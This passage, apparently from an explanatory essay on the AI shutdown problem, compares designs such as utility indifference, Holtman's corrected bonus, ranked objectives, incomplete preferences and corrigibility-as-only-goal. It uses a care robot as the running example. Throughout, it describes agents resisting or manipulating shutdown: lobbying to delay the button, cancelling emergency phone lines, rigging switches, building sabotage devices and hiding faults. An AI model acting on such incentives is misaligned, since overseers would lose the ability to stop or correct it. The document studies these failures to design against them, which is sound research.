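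Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the technique for any two goals with a switch between them, so a designer could use it for a robot that switches from doing laundry to rescuing people. However, the technique has three known defects.

The agent has no reason to keep its emergency mode working. For example, if a robot could make its normal work slightly more efficient by cancelling the phone line it uses to call ambulances, it would have an incentive to do so, even though this would make its emergency mode useless.

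| Choice | Normal | Emergency | Bonus | Worth in either branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the line | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Cancel the line | 10.1 | −1,000 | 1,010.1 | 10.1 |

The robot cancels the line, because the bonus makes up for any damage to the emergency branch. In Soares and colleagues' own example, an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make that machinery stop on command. They suspect this defect is built into the compensation and will be hard to remove.

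Like a safely interruptible agent, it plans as though nobody will ever press the button, so it doesn't prepare for a press even when it expects one.

Finally, the agent may rig the switch to go off after bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. With the arm in place, the coin must have come up heads if nobody has pressed the button, so the first term of the bonus rises to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if pressing the button on tails could keep tails from happening. Likewise, the care robot might rig the smoke alarm to sound whenever a wash goes wrong.

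### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) set out to repair these defects and tested the repairs on an agent that runs a simulated car factory for 25 time steps. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. After six steps, people press a button to stop petrol car production, and from then on each petrol car counts as −2. The agent can also build nine cars in a step instead of ten and use the remaining effort to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

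The agent still has a task in the second mode here, since the factory has to keep producing electric cars. Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the press, and when its lobbying was powerful enough, the delay lasted until the simulation ended.

Holtman's correction pays the agent a bonus at the moment of the press:

$$f_c=V_N-V_S.$$

$V_N$ is what the agent could earn from that moment on if the normal goal stayed in force, and $V_S$ is what it could earn under the emergency goal. In Holtman's comparison, the agent with this bonus did not lobby at any level of lobbying power.

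The calculation starts from the actual state when the button is pressed, so the agent can't improve the result by making bad news coincide with the press. Holtman tested this with a gamble that produced either 20 cars or none, and an arm that pressed the button after a loss. An agent with Soares and colleagues' bonus took the gamble even at a 30% chance of winning, while Holtman's agent took it only at 50% or higher. But Holtman's agent ignored the arm's effect on the button, so it would still build an arm if doing so took no resources. Holtman's remedy is to make interference take a lot of resources. For example, the agent could need a regular signed message from an operations centre to keep working normally, and to fake the message it would have to break the encryption or attack the centre.

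A separate penalty keeps the emergency mode working. The agent loses 10,000 points in any normal step when $V_S$ is below a set threshold. In one test, an outside process would disable electric car production at step 10, and the agent could prevent this at step 3 by giving up one car. It did so only with the penalty in place. The penalty would also stop the care robot from cancelling its phone line.

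The agent still doesn't plan for the switch. It would stop production to improve the petrol line just before the press, even though it could predict the press exactly and would never use the improvement. Holtman accepts this inefficiency in the design.

A planning agent may also agree to have its bonus removed. When an outsider offered free petrol cars in exchange, Holtman's agent refused four but accepted six, and then began to lobby. With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to its goal, it refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars, because the extra 5,000 cars were worth 10,000 points and offset the penalty. But Holtman warns that an agent with too high a penalty may devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from giant meteorites, and may give in to anyone who threatens to alter its goal.

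The agent can increase the bonus by lowering $V_S$, so it has an incentive to build a device that sabotages electric car production only if it detects an agent with the pure emergency goal. The device never goes off in reality, because the real agent always has the combined goal, but it does go off in the calculation of $V_S$, which uses a hypothetical agent with the emergency goal. Holtman found this failure while trying to complete a proof and fixed it by changing which hypothetical agent the calculation uses.

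Holtman claims that the finished design meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements, plus a sixth, that the agent must maintain the equipment its second mode needs. The proof covers the first and fifth requirements, and assumes that the agent can always keep its goal intact. The second and third depend on interference using up resources. The fourth depends partly on the expectation that advanced agents will have an incentive to ensure they can stop their helpers. The penalty also doesn't cover every helper. For example, it misses one that builds only petrol engines, because the score counts only finished cars. The design improves considerably on plain indifference, but it isn't a complete solution.

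A more recent attempt, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), claims to meet the first three requirements and the last for any goal, and the fourth with an extension. That would be an advantage over the off-switch game, in which the agent defers only because its goal is already the same as the human's.

### Putting shutdown first

Another approach replaces the single score with *ranked objectives*, also called lexicographic objectives. The agent puts its goals in strict order, as a rulebook can do with rules. If keeping the switch intact ranks above laundry, disabling the switch loses on the first objective, so the robot never compares 9 with 6.

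*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a reason for this approach by proving that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, one action shuts the agent down and earns 0 from then on, while another permanently replaces the agent's reward with a constant more than twice the usual maximum. An agent that maximises its total reward will prefer the second action. Holtman's agent doesn't have this incentive because it judges the future by its present goal. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the ranked framework provably meets the requirements without requiring the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

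*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for ranking. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of a lower good can make up for any loss of a higher one. The paper attaches a shutdown instruction to every act and requires preferences about the instruction and preferences about the rest of the act to be independent of each other.

But under a strict ranking, even a tiny gain in the first priority outweighs any loss in the others. If testing the ambulance modem again would raise its reliability from 99.9% to 99.91%, the robot should test it again and leave the laundry on the floor. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might waste valuable resources checking it over and over. A designer can instead rank "at least 99.9% reliable" first, so that the robot gets on with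 its chores once the modem reaches that level. Holtman's threshold works in much the same way.

Ranking also makes any loophole in the top objective more serious. Soares and colleagues object to adding penalties for manipulation because an agent with a motive to manipulate will search for methods the penalties don't cover. If the top objective protects the smoke alarm's battery but not its wiring, the robot still has a reason to cut the wires, because an alarm would interrupt the laundry.

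### Having no preference

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that the problem comes from an agent having any preference between being shut down and carrying on. As Thorstad explains, Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent with such a preference will reliably act on it by preventing the shutdown button from being pressed or causing it to be pressed. One assumption is that the agent's preferences are consistent, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Another is that it doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only what happens as a result.

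Indifference avoids a preference between the two branches only while they are exactly equal. Thornley proposes *incomplete preferences* instead, in which the agent prefers neither option and a small improvement to one doesn't change that. Suppose a robot is indifferent between a short run worth 2 and a long run worth 10. If the long run becomes worth 11, the robot prefers it. A robot with incomplete preferences still has no preference, so it has no reason to give anything up to change the odds. It needs no bonus, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that it needs no uncertainty about its objective, unlike the robot in the off-switch game.

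The condition is that the agent has preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. It will still do as much laundry as it can, whether it has two hours or five, but it won't act to get five hours instead of two.

Cullen and colleagues tried to train this into agents in 2026. Their agents collected coins on a grid, and could press a button that made the episode longer. The reward discouraged them from always choosing the same length. The researchers scored the agents on two measures:

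- *Neutrality* is $-\sum_l \Pr(l)\log_2\Pr(l)$, where $\Pr(l)$ is the probability that the episode has length $l$. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
- *Usefulness* compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in an episode of that length.

The agents came close to the maximum on both. Thorstad objects that an agent can score high on Usefulness while forgoing large rewards. If a long episode offers 1,000 coins and a short one offers 1, a fully neutral agent still chooses the short one half the time, and gets the maximum score for collecting its single coin. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and points out that it has no upper limit. A care robot trained this way might recharge its battery only half the time if a flat battery ended its run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge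 that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Thorstad also doubts that the tax is necessary. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, and a request can change that preference. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat something disgusting off the pavement, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the robot concludes from the request that carrying on has a 10% chance of a disaster worth −100 and is otherwise worth 10. Carrying on is then worth $0.9\times10-0.1\times100=-1$, so the robot will stop if stopping is worth 0.

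This reply works only if the robot's own goal counts the disaster as bad. A robot whose only goal is clean laundry has no reason to avoid a disaster that leaves the washing machine running. Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would destroy humanity, and the argument does show that this claim needs more support than the theorem provides. But designers have a reason to include a switch because an agent might care about the wrong things.

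### Correction as the only goal

All of these designs try to reconcile the switch with some other goal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose removing the other goal, so that the agent's only aim is to keep its principal able to understand, guide, correct and stop it. Harms's Cora stories are based on the same idea. Such an agent would do the laundry because its principal asked, and disabling the switch would defeat its only aim.

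They illustrate the aim with short cases meant for training a language model. An agent that finds the refrigerator open should close it and tell the principal, since food can be warmed up later but not unspoiled. If the principal says to throw away everything in the pantry, an agent that gives the good tins to a food bank has failed, because it is pursuing something other than the principal's control. And an agent should draw cats when told to, even though cat pictures do nothing for anyone's control, because obeying orders is part of how the principal corrects it. (The training text replaces "corrigible" with an invented word, "anapartistic", since language models already associate the usual term with ethics and with balancing many people's interests.)

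*0. CAST*, Harms's introduction to the idea, argues that training an agent to have corrigibility as one of several aims is probably a mistake. The worked example shows why, since the robot again has something to gain from disabling the switch as soon as it values laundry for its own sake.

Potham and Harms also hope that corrigibility reinforces itself. A nearly corrigible agent would help its principal find its remaining faults, and so become more corrigible. Whether this happens depends on what the fault is. A robot that values its principal's approval instead of her control over it might look almost the same as a corrigible one, but it would have a reason to hide any fault she would disapprove of.

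The proposal is still largely untested. Potham and Harms set out a programme of experiments on models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters but report no results. When Wilbin interviewed Harms in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had followed.

It also makes the principal's character very important, so Potham and Harms call for certified principals, audits, and technical limits on some harmful actions whatever the principal orders. Those limits would have to work from outside the agent's goals, because an agent that valued them for their own sake would have a second goal.

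### When the second mode has work to do

Most of this research assumes that the second mode shuts the agent down. Arbital's *Shutdown problem* divides the task into writing a goal that really means "suspend yourself safely" and building an agent that accepts the switch to that goal. Both parts become harder if the agent has to rescue someone in the second mode.

The second mode's goal is hard to write even when that mode is just shutdown. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent in the middle of a building project should stop its machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or spend days dismantling what it has built. Holtman suggests that the second mode should just make the agent quickly accept new instructions, so that people can decide on the details at the time. That suits a fault in a factory, but not an emergency such as a woman lying alone in her hallway, when there may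 be nobody able to give instructions.

The table sets out how each design would probably handle a smoke alarm that switches the care robot from laundry to rescue.

| Design | Would the robot disable the alarm? | Would it stay ready for a rescue? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | no | no |
| Holtman's design | no, if interfering costs something | yes, up to the threshold |
| Emergency mode ranked first | no, unless it finds a loophole | yes, at any cost to the laundry |
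| Incomplete preferences | perhaps | only if its goal rewards rescues |
| Corrigibility as the only goal | no, if the alarm is part of the principal's control | yes, for the same reason |

Readiness hardly matters for a robot that only has to switch itself off, but a rescue takes battery power and a working gripper. Suppose a bigger battery reserve means 0.2 fewer units of laundry a day but raises the value of a rescue from 20 to 90, and there is a 1% chance of an emergency each day. The reserve adds an expected $0.01\times70=0.7$ a day, which is more than the 0.2 lost, so the robot should keep it. A robot designed with utility indifference won't keep it, but Holtman's robot will if the threshold is between 20 and 90. If the designer sets the threshold at 95, the robot can never reach it and incurs the penalty every day, whatever it does.

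Incomplete preferences fail here for a different reason. Thornley's condition removes preferences between runs of different lengths, but a rescue doesn't have to shorten the run. The robot may therefore prefer five hours of laundry to four hours of laundry and one of rescue, and disable the alarm to avoid the rescue. A designer could also remove the robot's preferences between runs with an emergency and runs without one, but the robot would then have no reason to prevent a fire.

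Giving a stop command top priority can also conflict with the rescue, because a robot holding the woman should put her down safely before it stops. Requiring shutdown preferences to be independent of everything else would rule out that exception.

A rescue mode, however, allows a simpler remedy than shutdown does. The designer should include the woman's safety in the normal goal as well as in the emergency one. The worked example assumed that disabling the switch let normal operation continue at its full value of 10, even during a fire. If the normal goal instead gives a value of −50 to a fire that the robot ignores, disabling the alarm is worth $0.5\times10+0.5\times(-50)-1=-21$. Leaving it alone is still worth 6, so the robot needs no bonus. Including her safety in the normal goal can't be the only protection, because the emergency mode is partly there to catch mistakes in that goal.

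For a robot with limited abilities, a physical barrier may be enough. Holtman notes that the designers of a self-driving car can fit an off switch that nothing under the car's control can damage or block. The care robot's designer could mount the smoke alarm out of reach and give the backup controller its own modem. The barrier is much weaker if an agent can act through other people and machines. For example, a robot that can send messages could ask the woman's daughter to take out the alarm's battery.
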